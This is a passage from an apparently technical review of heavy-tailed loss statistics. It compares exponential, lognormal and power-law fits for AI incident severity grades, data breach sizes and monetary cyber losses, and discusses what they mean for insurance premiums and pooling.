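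The next table shows how much this matters by keeping the 332 incidents above $10,000 and changing only the size that the ten largest exceeded. The averages are means per recorded incident, with losses capped at $1 trillion. The exponential and the power law cover only losses above $10,000, while the lognormal covers the whole file.

| Size that the ten incidents exceeded | Tail index of the power law | Capped mean, exponential | Capped mean, lognormal | Capped mean, power law |
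|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.22 | $6.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| $100 million | 0.38 | $6.3 million | $52 million | $320 million |
| $1 million | 0.76 | $65,000 | $48,000 | $760,000 |

If the ten losses exceeded $100 billion, the three curves give similar averages, because the cap is only ten times that amount. If they exceeded only $1 million, the averages are about 7,000 times lower under the power law and about 100,000 times lower under the other two curves. Within any one row, the choice of curve changes the average by a factor of 51 at most. For these data, the meaning of the top grade therefore affects the estimate more than the choice of curve does.

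All three tail indices are below 1, so the power law has an infinite mean in each row. The lognormal always has a finite mean, but in the top row that mean is of little use without the cap, because it would be about $10^20 per incident, roughly a million times the world's yearly output.

The lower rows show corrections for possible errors, assuming that no other incident exceeded the stated size. For the bottom row to be right, most incidents at levels 3 and 4 would also have to be graded too high. The gap in the scale matters much less. If level 5 began at $10 billion, the tail index would rise only from 0.22 to 0.25.

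### How often the grades are wrong

A small error rate could explain the ten level 5 incidents. If the grader wrongly gave level 5 to one in 150 of the other incidents, it would produce about ten false catastrophes. Errors also tend to inflate the tail, because far more incidents can be wrongly moved up from the low levels than down from the top.

According to Mylius, spot checks in April 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The scale probably still ran from 0 to 10 then, so a point was a smaller step than a level is now. For some incidents the ratings differed much more, partly because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Categories with measurable harm, such as financial loss, had fewer errors than those that depended on wording.

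More recently, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has stated that the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. For severity, that is a low standard. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers independently graded ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This value is usually labelled "fair", the second-lowest of the five labels for agreement above chance.

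The pilot could hardly test the top level. Ten incidents drawn at random from the export would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the ten graded level 5 for direct financial harm. A model may match experts well overall and still be wrong about most of the incidents that determine the tail. The initiative plans a larger validation study and will regrade the whole database with a newer model, so the ten level 5 grades may change.

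Language models may also be biased towards high grades. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, used language models to rate the severity of factual errors in other models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. An audit found that 33.5% of the ratings of 2 were too high, compared with 13.7% for human raters. The task was different from grading incidents, but this kind of error would make the tracker's tail look too heavy.

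### How news coverage distorts the tail

Even perfect grades would describe only the incidents that reached the database. Abraham and colleagues warn that media reports leave out many minor events and over-represent high-profile ones. They studied self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, so news coverage can be compared with an independent record. In the AI Incident Database they found 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They conclude that statistical models of such counts cannot determine risk without expert judgment.

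The effect on a fitted curve depends on how the chance of news coverage grows with the loss. Suppose a loss 1,000 times larger is ten times as likely to make the news. The chance of coverage then grows as the cube root of the loss, and a true tail index of 0.8 appears in the database as 0.47. If the news instead covers every loss above some size, the tail index above that size is correct. The average per incident is still too high, because many small incidents are missing. The yearly total is less distorted, since those incidents would add little to it.

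Companies may also keep large losses out of the news. If the biggest losses are the easiest to hide, the database could make the tail look too light, and no one could detect this error from the graded data alone.

Merging events into one incident affects the tail in a similar way to selective coverage. Paeth and colleagues describe the difficulty of deciding where one incident ends and another begins. The database treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident, although a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Another entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. If 1,000 people each lost $9,000 to the same faulty system, their losses could be recorded as 1,000 incidents at level 1 or as one $9 million incident at level 3.

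A database can reasonably record related events as one incident or as several. An insurer that covers the company behind the system cares about the combined loss, while a researcher who estimates the risk to one user may not. But the rule varies from case to case, because journalists often combine events into a larger story, and reports may lack the details that editors would need to separate them.

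Missing loss figures have the opposite effect. Editors often cannot find out how many people an incident harmed, and sometimes nobody knows. For each type of harm, the MIT AI Risk Initiative assigns level 1 to incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large unreported loss can be graded as negligible. In a proper fit, an incident with an unknown loss would add no information about severity, but grading it level 1 makes it count as evidence of a small loss.

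In *CSETv0*, an earlier AI Incident Database grading project, two human annotators independently classified each of about 100 incidents. They could not tell whether harm had occurred in 44 of them, and judged that it had occurred in 41 and nearly occurred in 15. They rated the overall severity as negligible in 46 incidents and severe in only six. Those ratings also counted harm that nearly happened, so a near miss could be rated "severe". Annotators were to record the total financial cost only if someone had reported it.

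The kinds of incident in the database are also changing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. A single curve fitted to all years would mix these with older failures of cars and recommendation systems, which may have had different tails.

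### What rankings can and cannot measure

Some researchers use only the order of the levels, which avoids having to assign each level a value. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AIH score for this purpose. The score is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level, from lowest to highest. A higher score means more of the incidents lie at high levels.

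The score needs no dollar values, but it treats the steps between levels as equal. Vei and colleagues note that it is a linear transformation of an older index based on the average rank. A move from level 1 to level 2 therefore counts as much as a move from level 4 to level 5, although in dollars the second step is at least ten thousand times larger than the first.

In the tracker's data, Giudici and colleagues found the highest AIH score for direct harm in malicious content, at 0.359, followed by civil rights and privacy. Environmental harm had the lowest score, at 0.250. These scores are useful for comparing the typical grades of different types of harm, but the score for financial harm would be 0.3063 whether level 5 meant $1 million or $100 billion, so it can't be used to distinguish between the rows in the table of averages above.

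Giudici and colleagues also computed a second kind of measure, based on Lorenz zonoids. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally a quantity such as income is spread over a population, and a zonoid extends it to several quantities. Here the quantities were the numbers of incidents at each of the five levels for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The second measure almost reversed the ranking, putting environmental harm first, at 0.461, and malicious content last, at 0.359.

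The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels, regardless of which levels they are. If every incident had level 1 for all three kinds of harm, the index would be 0.462. Environmental harm ranks first because almost all incidents did negligible environmental damage. The index would be the same if they had all been catastrophic. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they suggest that it may help to identify priorities for mitigation. Their AIH scores seem a better guide for that purpose.

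Neither measure can estimate a tail index, an average loss or the probability of a loss larger than any on record. All three estimates require an assumption about the size of the harm at each grade, which both measures omit by design.

### Published fits and assumed curves

No published study appears to have compared how well an exponential, a lognormal and a power law fit recorded AI incidents. The closest is Wang's study of language model errors. Wang collected answers from 21 models to 10,000 questions, graded the errors in steps of 0.5 and fitted five curves to each model's grades. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four and an exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model.

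The harm from AI incidents could still follow a power law, because Wang's curves describe grades, and a grade may be closer to the logarithm of the harm than to the harm itself. Earthquake magnitudes work this way, and Wang borrows the formula seismologists use for them. If each additional grade meant 100 times as much harm, an exponential curve for the grades would be a power law for the harm. Wang also accepts that a scale with a maximum of 4 cannot support claims about the far tail.

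Two of Wang's checks suggest that it may be hard to learn about tails from five grades. Wang ranked the models by how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased, then merged the original nine grades into five and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.16. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. Errors became rarer with severity at similar rates on easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on hard ones.

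Other researchers assume a curve without fitting it to incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates how a regulator might handle a large volume of reports about AI risks. It uses a lognormal for the cost of examining a report and a power law for the potential damage, with a tail index of 3 for reports from ordinary users, 2 for organised crowdsourcing and 1.5 for experts. The researchers chose these values to resemble patterns in earlier studies of risk reporting. All three damage curves have a finite mean, unlike every power law in the illustration above, so the simulation is little help in deciding how a regulator should prepare for tails that heavy.

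Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they designed insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing code or moving money, in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. No history of closed insurance claims exists yet for such agents, so the researchers calculated losses with fixed rules based on the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the contract terms. Their method cut the average pricing error in a simulated portfolio from $17,700 to $569. The losses in that portfolio also come from assumed rules, so the smaller error is not evidence about how large real losses can get.

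## Data breaches: similar records read as lognormal and as power law

Data breaches have been publicly documented for longer than AI incidents, and the number of personal records exposed provides a measure of their severity. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the tail. Four studies of overlapping lists of breaches fitted different curves and reached different conclusions about whether breaches were getting larger. Their limits on the size of a breach ranged from 200 million records to none.

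### The four studies

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a power law with a tail index of 0.7 for breaches of more than 70,000 records, which implies an infinite mean. The tail looked the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. They tested the power law only against a stretched exponential, not a lognormal, and the stretched exponential fitted better only below that threshold.

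In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted more than 20 curves to breaches of every size listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Only the lognormal passed their goodness-of-fit test. They then separated malicious breaches, such as hacks and thefts by insiders, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. The malicious breaches followed a lognormal with a median of 3,141 records, and the negligent ones followed a skewed version of the lognormal with a median of 383.

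*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) fitted a truncated power law, which allows no breach above a maximum size. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) fitted one to recent hacks and compared it with a lognormal.

| Study | Data | Threshold | Fit | Largest breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
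| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, mainly US, 2000 to November 2008 | 70,000 records | Power law, tail index 0.7 ± 0.1 | No forecast |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2,253 US breaches, 2005 to September 2015 | None | Lognormal for malicious breaches, σ = 3.28 | 16% chance of at least 130 million within three years |
| Wheatley and colleagues (2015) | 619 breaches worldwide, 2007 to April 2015 | 50,000 records | Truncated power law, tail index falling from 0.57 to 0.37 | Maximum of about 200 million, growing 50% in five years |
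| Wheatley and colleagues (2019) | 167 US hacks, 2014 to September 2017 | 25,000 records | Truncated power law with tail index 0.3, or lognormal | Assumed maximum of 10 billion |

### What the curve and the threshold explain

The lognormal and the power law differ much less when both describe breaches of the same sizes. Edwards and colleagues say that the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal, and a calculation supports them. The next table gives the tail index an analyst would get by fitting a power law to a very large sample from their lognormal for malicious breaches.

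| Threshold | Tail index |
|---|---|
| 10,000 records | 0.45 |
| 70,000 records | 0.57 |
| 1 million records | 0.76 |
| 10 million records | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 70,000 records, the index is 0.57, not far from the published 0.7 ± 0.1. Changing the threshold can double the index even when the underlying curve stays the same, so published indices are hard to compare unless their thresholds are similar.

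The lognormal's good fit over the whole range is weak evidence about extreme breaches. Half of the malicious breaches exposed fewer than about 3,000 records, and ordinary breaches like these dominate a goodness-of-fit test. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their fit is not exact above 1 million records, but when they fitted the breaches of at least 500,000 records separately, a lognormal described those too.

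The threshold can't explain the much lower index for recent hacks. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) fitted a plain power law at three thresholds and got an index of 0.35 at both 25,000 and 100,000 records, and 0.40 at 1 million. The lognormal from 2016 would have given 0.50 at the lowest threshold and 0.76 at the highest, so recent hacks have a heavier tail than that lognormal.

The truncated power law and a newly fitted lognormal were statistically indistinguishable, and both fit better than the plain power law. But at the lowest threshold, the new lognormal's centre on the log scale, μ, was −12.8 with a standard error of 13, which puts the median breach far below a single record. Only the extreme right tail of this lognormal describes any data, and there a lognormal is hard to tell from a power law.

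### Are breaches growing?

Edwards and colleagues found no growth in the size or number of breaches over ten years, either overall or among breaches of at least 500,000 records. They argue that heavy tails make ordinary variation look like a trend. One industry report's figures implied that the number of exposed records rose 282% in a year, even after correction for a breach first reported as far too large. In simulations from Edwards and colleagues' model, which has no trend over time, 17.6% of year-to-year changes were at least that big.

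Wheatley and colleagues (2015) agreed that the number of large breaches was steady, at about 76 a year worldwide, but found that the breaches were getting larger. The 2019 study found that the growth came from hacks. Hacks above 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year and those above 1 million about 19%, while lost devices, accidental disclosures and insider thefts stayed roughly level. In a moving window of 50 hacks, the tail index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015.

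Differences in grouping and dates help reconcile these results. The 2016 study's malicious group combined 469 hacks with 312 insider thefts and card frauds, which would have diluted a trend confined to hacks. Its data also ended in September 2015, two years before the 2019 study's. The 2019 evidence for growth seems stronger because it separates hacks from other breaches, though a window of 50 events gives a noisy estimate.

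Small breaches may also be becoming more common. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that between 2016 and mid-2020, reports in Indiana's smallest size class, 0 to 249, grew by an average of 20% a quarter, compared with 10% for California's breaches above 499. Better reporting could explain some of this growth. Either way, more small breaches in the data would change a lognormal fitted to all sizes, but not a tail index fitted only to breaches above 50,000 records.

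### The largest possible breach

A hacker cannot steal more records than a database holds, so breach sizes must have a maximum. For a power law with threshold u, tail index a and maximum m, truncation gives

P(severity > x) = [(u/x)^a − (u/m)^a] / [1 − (u/m)^a], for x between u and m

Unlike the capped mean, truncation assumes that losses above the maximum never happen.

Wheatley and colleagues (2015) estimated the maximum breach size by fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the logarithms of the 50 largest breaches, those above about 5.4 million records. The fitted curve had a negative shape parameter ξ and implied a maximum of 224 million records for 2015. This was close to the largest breaches already on record. The researchers warned that the estimate might not hold, because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users.

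The assumed maximum barely affects the chance of a 10-million-record hack, but it largely determines the average. The table varies only the maximum. Its other settings come from the 2019 forecasting model, which has a tail index of 0.35 above 10,000 records and about 39 hacks above that size every six months.

| Assumed maximum | Chance that a hack exceeds 10 million records | Average records per hack | Expected total in six months |
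|---|---|---|---|
| 224 million | 6.1% | 3.7 million | 0.15 billion |
| 3 billion | 7.8% | 20 million | 0.8 billion |
| 10 billion | 8.2% | 43 million | 1.7 billion |
| 100 billion | 8.6% | 190 million | 7.5 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the maximum multiplies the average by about 4.5. We can't use the world's population to choose the right row, because one person can have many accounts. A survey of the largest existing databases would be a better basis for the maximum than the largest breach so far. Even a justified maximum may not help an insurer much. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, prove that pooling independent risks with a tail index below 1 can fail to reduce an insurer's risk even when the distributions are truncated.

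### How the forecasts turned out

On 14 December 2016 Yahoo reported a breach that affected three billion accounts, the largest in the data used by *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021). That is 13 times the estimated maximum for 2015 and about five times the total that Wheatley and colleagues had expected from all large breaches in 2016.

The next table compares what three of the fits implied for the United States in the three years from September 2015. Edwards and colleagues published the 16% figure. The others are rough calculations from the fitted curves, using about 73 malicious breaches a year for the lognormal, 40 breaches a year of more than 70,000 records for the power law, and 50 a year of more than 50,000 records for the truncated power law.

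| Fit | At least one breach of 130 million or more | At least one breach of 3 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 16% | 0.3% |
| Power law, tail index 0.7 | 46% | 7% |
| Truncated power law, maximum 224 million | 80% | 0% |

At least two breaches passed 130 million records in that period, including Yahoo's and the 2017 breach of about 145 million records at the credit bureau Equifax. The lognormal forecast put the chance of two or more at about 1.4% if breaches arrive independently. Breach sizes are correlated over time, so the true figure under that model would be somewhat higher. The plain power law did best on the Yahoo breach, although later data rejected it in favour of curves that bend downwards. The truncated curve gave the highest probability of breaches of 130 million but ruled out Yahoo's, which mattered most.

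For the second half of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues (2019) predicted a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the United States and a 5% chance of more than about 7 billion. They report a provisional outcome of about 4.5 billion. This is nine times the median and just below the 90th percentile of 5.4 billion in their table, although they call it close to the median. The outcome is compatible with the forecast, but almost any total up to several billion would have been too.

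More recently, Sadefo Kamdem and Selambi Kapsa (2025), in *CyberRisk Prediction using Machine Learning and Extreme Value Theory*, report that the number of affected records in the Clearinghouse data for 2005 to 2020 follows a Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail. Their result is weak evidence about the far tail because they fitted the distribution to breach sizes predicted by a random forest. A random forest averages over similar past cases, so it cannot predict a breach larger than any it was trained on.

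Recent totals also depend heavily on single events. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 343 million people affected in the first half of 2026. About four-fifths of them come from one breach, at the education software company Instructure, and nobody has verified the company's figure. Under a power law, the largest breach typically makes up about 30% of the total if the tail index is 0.7 and about 65% if it is 0.35, but one half-year of data isn't enough to tell which index fits better.

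Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, found no record count for 15,732 of 38,424 breaches in the Clearinghouse data for 2008 to 2021. If the breaches without counts tend to be small, they hardly change a tail fitted above a high threshold, but if they include large ones, the forecasts above used too low a rate. Estimates also depend on what counts as one breach, as they do for AI incidents. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors* (2026), the database now links all organisations hit through the same supplier, so analysts can count such a group as one breach or as many.

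### From records to dollars

A tail index estimated from record counts must be converted before it can be applied to dollars. Suppose a breach of R records costs k × R^b dollars, and R follows a power law with tail index a. The cost exceeds y when R exceeds (y/k)^(1/b), and the probability of that falls as y^(−a/b), so the tail index in dollars is a/b. When b is below 1, cost grows more slowly than the number of records, and the dollar tail is lighter than the record tail. For example, if a and b are both 0.7, the dollar index is 1.0, the highest value at which the mean is infinite.

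Evidence on large breaches supports a b well below 1. In 2014, Jacobs estimated b at 0.76 from the Ponemon Institute's surveys of breach costs. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) shows that his formula overestimates the cost of very large breaches. The formula gives $79 million for a breach of 1 million records that cost about $39 million, and $1.5 billion for one of 50 million records that cost $350 million. Farkas and colleagues lowered b to 0.57 to match such cases, a recalibration that the same paper calls very rough. Romanosky found a b of 0.3 in a different dataset that included larger breaches.

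| Value of b | Dollar index if the record index is 0.7 | Dollar index if the record index is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost per record) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 0.57 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.17 |

The mean cost is finite only if b is smaller than the record index, so uncertainty about b can matter as much as the choice between 0.7 and 0.35 for that index. The lognormal is also sensitive to b, because b multiplies its σ. For the malicious breaches in the 2016 study, the mean number of records is about 216 times the median, but with b at 0.57, the mean cost is only about six times the median cost.

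The cost per record falls steeply as breaches get larger. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite an average of $148 for breaches of up to 100,000 records, about $7 at 50 million, and media estimates of $1 to $5 for larger breaches. Edwards and colleagues projected that US breaches would cost between $8.9 billion and $179 billion over three years at a flat $201 per record, but between $3.9 billion and $19.9 billion under Jacobs's formula.

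The conversion depends on how closely cost follows record count. Random variation around the formula leaves the tail index at a/b, provided that costs many times higher than the formula predicts are rare enough. But the costliest breaches may be costly for reasons unrelated to their record counts. In simulations where the two were only weakly linked at the extremes, *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* found that the average error grew almost one-for-one with the loss.

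Company costs also leave out much of the harm to the people whose data leaked. Alkarmi and colleagues estimated victims' losses from identity theft, including health care and lost time. For the Equifax breach, they estimated $264 million to $1.72 billion, or roughly $2 to $12 per record, compared with a settlement capped at $700 million. For the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, even their lower estimate was 16 times the settlement.

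## Monetary cyber losses: whether an average exists

Converting breached records into dollars gave tail indices from 0.35 to 2.33. The mean loss is infinite if the index is below 1 and finite if it is above 1. Some datasets record the cost of each incident, so they need no conversion, but researchers who have analysed them still disagree about whether the average loss is finite. Studies of commercial databases mostly find tail indices below 1, while a study of complaints to the French police finds an index of about 1.24.

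### Commercial databases

Advisen, a US company that supplies data to insurers, collects cyber incidents from news reports, regulators and breach notification sites. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) analysed its records for 2008 to 2020. Of 132,126 incidents, only 3,792 had both a dollar loss and full details of the company's size. They calculated Hill estimates over a range of thresholds for each business sector and each type of incident. Most estimates were below 0.5, and the researchers concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

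Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, reached a similar conclusion from three databases. They had 5,789 dollar losses from Advisen and 2,123 from SAS OpRisk, which lists business losses above $100,000 from failures of people, processes and systems. The third source, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, has no dollar losses. Besides the Hill estimator, they used a regression of rank on size, where the largest loss has rank 1:

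log(rank − 1/2) = constant − a × log(size)

This method fits a straight line to a cumulative plot, and subtracting one half reduces its bias in small samples. They report an infinite mean "in most cases". Both studies draw heavily on Advisen data, so they are not independent evidence.

Studies of cyber losses disagree on whether the tail is changing. Eling and colleagues found that the tail index fell over time for malicious incidents but stayed level or rose for negligent ones. Malavasi and colleagues found in their regressions that the index rose over time for malicious data breaches, phishing and extortion, although the scale of the losses also grew. A model comparison in their appendix suggests that the index should not depend on time. Slow reporting makes any such trend hard to trust. According to Eling and colleagues, incidents entered the Advisen database an average of 836 days after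 someone first noticed them.

### A lognormal for the same losses

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses 4,667 Advisen losses from the same period. The median loss was $108,000 and the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. The mean is above the 90th percentile of $6.4 million, so more than nine in ten incidents cost less than the average. The largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 incidents, add up to roughly as much as all the others.

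The $16.8 million mean seems to come from the fitted lognormal curve, not directly from the losses. A lognormal with a median of $108,000 and a σ of 3.18 reproduces the reported mean and the 90th and 95th percentiles almost exactly. The reported averages for each type of incident imply a plain average of $10.8 million, which is 100 times the median and still above the 90th percentile.

The next table compares this lognormal with the shares of losses that Shevchenko and colleagues report. The last column gives the tail index of a power law fitted to the lognormal above each size, as in the earlier table for malicious breaches.

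| Size | Recorded share above it | Share under the lognormal | Tail index of a fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | not reported | 77% | 0.28 |
| $2 million | 15% | 18% | 0.58 |
| $10 million | 5% | 7.7% | 0.70 |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.88 |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.20% | 1.08 |

The lognormal fits well even at $1 billion, and its mean is $16.8 million. Yet a power law fitted to losses drawn from this lognormal would have an index below 1 at every threshold up to about $400 million, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

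Low thresholds probably explain many of the very low published indices. Malavasi and colleagues fitted generalized Pareto curves using the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the curve. For eight of their 14 incident types, this meant no threshold, and one fit included a loss of $50.

Peters and colleagues fitted some of their power laws to all the losses in a sector, starting from the smallest. In the information sector, the smallest loss was $1 and the fitted tail index was 0.09. With that index, about 90 of the 668 recorded losses (13%) would exceed $5 billion, but the largest was $5 billion. The index describes how widely the ordinary losses are spread and should not be used to estimate the far tail.

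Malavasi and colleagues fitted both the lognormal and the generalized Pareto to all 3,792 losses. The lognormal scored better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected both distributions. When each of the 14 incident types was tested separately, the lognormal was not rejected at the 5% level for 11 of them. One of those 11 was malicious data breaches (719 incidents), for which the test did reject the generalized Pareto.

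The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that also works with Advisen's data, fits lognormal curves to cyber losses. Neither these fits nor the model comparison can settle whether cyber losses have a finite mean. Every lognormal has one, so choosing a lognormal assumes the answer, and ordinary losses mostly determine these fits, as they did for data breaches.

The largest losses are better evidence, but there are few of them. The shares in the table correspond to about 65 losses above $100 million, of which about eight exceeded $1 billion. A power law through these two points has a tail index of 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.2. An index below 0.5 would fit badly, because it predicts more than 20 losses above $1 billion. But the interval includes 1, so the largest losses in the Advisen data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

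### Complaints to the French police

The main evidence for a finite mean comes from complaints to the Gendarmerie nationale, which polices France's rural areas and smaller towns. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) studied 208,037 cybercrime complaints from July 2015 to April 2019. About 71% gave no amount or zero, which left 60,985 losses. The median loss was €522, the mean €3,477 and the maximum €8.07 million.

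Dacorogna and colleagues fitted one model to all the losses, with a lognormal distribution for ordinary losses and a generalized Pareto distribution for the tail. The model can include an exponential section between the two, but the fitted version has none. An algorithm set the parameters and the threshold together by minimising the distance between the fitted and recorded distributions, both overall and in the tail. The resulting threshold was €10,000, with 2,994 losses above it, and the tail index was 1.24.

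The researchers also tried other methods on the same losses. They reported some of the results as values of ξ, which are converted here into tail indices.

| Method | Share of losses above the threshold | Tail index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm | 4.9% | 1.24 (1.21 to 1.26) |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.9% | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.08) |
| Hill estimator, same threshold | 4.9% | 1.04 (0.73 to 1.82) |
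| Hill estimator, other thresholds | 2.5% | 1.17 |
| | 0.55% | 1.37 |
| | 0.4% | 1.47 |
| | 0.23% | 1.61 |

Every estimate of the tail index is above 1, which supports a finite mean. The index also rises with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. But two of the three intervals include 1. The Hill interval looks too wide, because the usual formula with 2,994 losses gives 1.00 to 1.08, though even this range is very close to 1.

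The narrow interval for 1.24 measures only how much the answer from Dacorogna and colleagues' own method varies, not how much different methods disagree. They obtained it by refitting their model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the losses each time. The model also underestimates part of the tail. It puts 3.4% of losses above €10,000, although 4.9% were that large, and it estimates the 99.5th percentile at about €45,000, when the recorded value was about €87,000. It is more accurate further out, where it overestimates the average of the worst 0.23% of losses by 16%, compared with 191% for the Hill fit with an index of 1.17.

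Even if the mean is finite, these data do not determine it well. For losses above €10,000, the average is about €52,000 under the algorithm's estimate, €263,000 under the Hill estimate and €486,000 under maximum likelihood. At the lower end of the maximum likelihood interval, it is infinite. Given the total of all losses of €500 or more, the recorded average for losses above €10,000 was at most €69,000. This favours the lowest estimate but does not rule out the others, because the average of a sample from a very heavy tail is usually below the true mean.

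### Why the datasets disagree

The French and American data describe different victims. Most of the French complaints came from individuals, even among the largest losses, and 87.5% of complaints for €500 or more concerned fraud. Advisen covers organisations, more than 80% of them in the United States. The median loss in Advisen is about 200 times the French one. The French tail begins at €10,000, well below Advisen's median, and ends at €8 million, about where the losses that matter most to a large insurer begin.

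Public reporting can also make a tail look heavier, as it can for AI incidents. Suppose the true tail index were 1.1 but the estimate from Advisen's records were 0.4. Selection alone could explain the gap only if a loss ten times larger were about five times as likely to enter the data. That may be plausible, since most small losses never reach the news or a court. Amounts are also missing for more than 96% of Advisen's incidents, and larger losses may be more likely to have a published figure.

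Eling and colleagues tested for such a bias by studying what happened when US states introduced breach notification laws, and found no strong evidence that it was serious. However, those laws require companies to disclose breaches but not necessarily their cost, so the test may miss selection in which dollar amounts are reported.

Police complaints are a selective sample too. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number of ransomware cases is roughly 250 times the number of complaints. The tail estimated from the French complaints looks too light if companies with large losses avoid the police, and too heavy if people with small losses don't bother to complain.

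The two sources also have different recording errors. According to Peters and colleagues, an Advisen loss can combine legal fees, lost income, fines and damages, some of which courts awarded but nobody paid in full. Losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded. Most of the French errors came from a missing decimal point, which could turn €500.00 into €50,000. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest amounts against the written complaints and corrected the errors they found, so their largest losses are probably more reliable than Advisen's.

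### How the tail changes a premium

Peters and colleagues studied what happens to insurance premiums if the largest Advisen losses are unreliable. They used a trimmed Hill estimator, which leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses and adjusts the formula to account for the omission. If the data follow a power law exactly, trimming makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A large change in the estimate after trimming therefore suggests that either the largest recorded losses are wrong or the data do not follow a power law.

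They then calculated the highest premium that a risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay for cover of up to $100 million per loss. Trimming lowered this premium by up to 86% for finance and insurance and 93% for administrative services. In both sectors, removing any losses at all moved the tail index above 1. For the information sector, professional services and public administration, the largest reductions in the premium were between 99.3% and 99.6%, although the tails mostly remained heavy.

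An insurer that drops the largest losses from its data will set premiums too low if those losses were real. Advisen's database has only about eight losses above $1 billion, so the insurer could check each one against court records and company accounts before deciding whether to drop it.

The policy limit affects how much the tail matters. The next table shows the average payout, or capped mean, for a loss that follows a power law above $1 million.

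| Policy limit | Tail index 0.5 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5.3 million | $3.3 million | $2.8 million |
| $100 million | $19 million | $5.6 million | $3.8 million |
| $10 billion | $199 million | $10 million | $4.7 million |
| None | infinite | infinite | $5.2 million |

The heaviest of these tails costs the insurer about twice as much as the lightest when the policy limit is $10 million, and 42 times as much when it is $10 billion. An insurer that sells only small policies can therefore set a reasonable price without knowing whether the mean is finite. Dacorogna and colleagues note that reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, offer only limited cover when the index is 1 or below.

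Malavasi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the same company value and limit. They calculated how wealthy a risk-averse insurer would have to be to accept the premium. For malicious data breaches with a tail index below 1, the insurer would need more than e^20 (about 485 million) times the wealth of the insured company. That is thousands of times the world's yearly output, for a policy that pays at most $100 million per loss. The figure is not a realistic estimate of the capital an insurer needs, because in a model like this the required wealth can grow without limit as the premium approaches the expected claims. It may only mean that the company would not pay enough to attract an insurer.

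### Why pooling can fail

Insurance normally works because a large group of independent losses is more predictable than a single one. But if the tail index is below 1 and losses have no limit, sharing them increases each member's risk of an extreme bill.

Suppose that n companies each face one independent loss from the same power law, with smallest size s, and agree to split the total equally. A company pays more than x if the total exceeds n × x. For very large x, this almost always happens because a single loss exceeds n × x. Any of the n losses could be the one, so the probability is about

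n × (s/(n × x))^a = n^(1−a) × (s/x)^a

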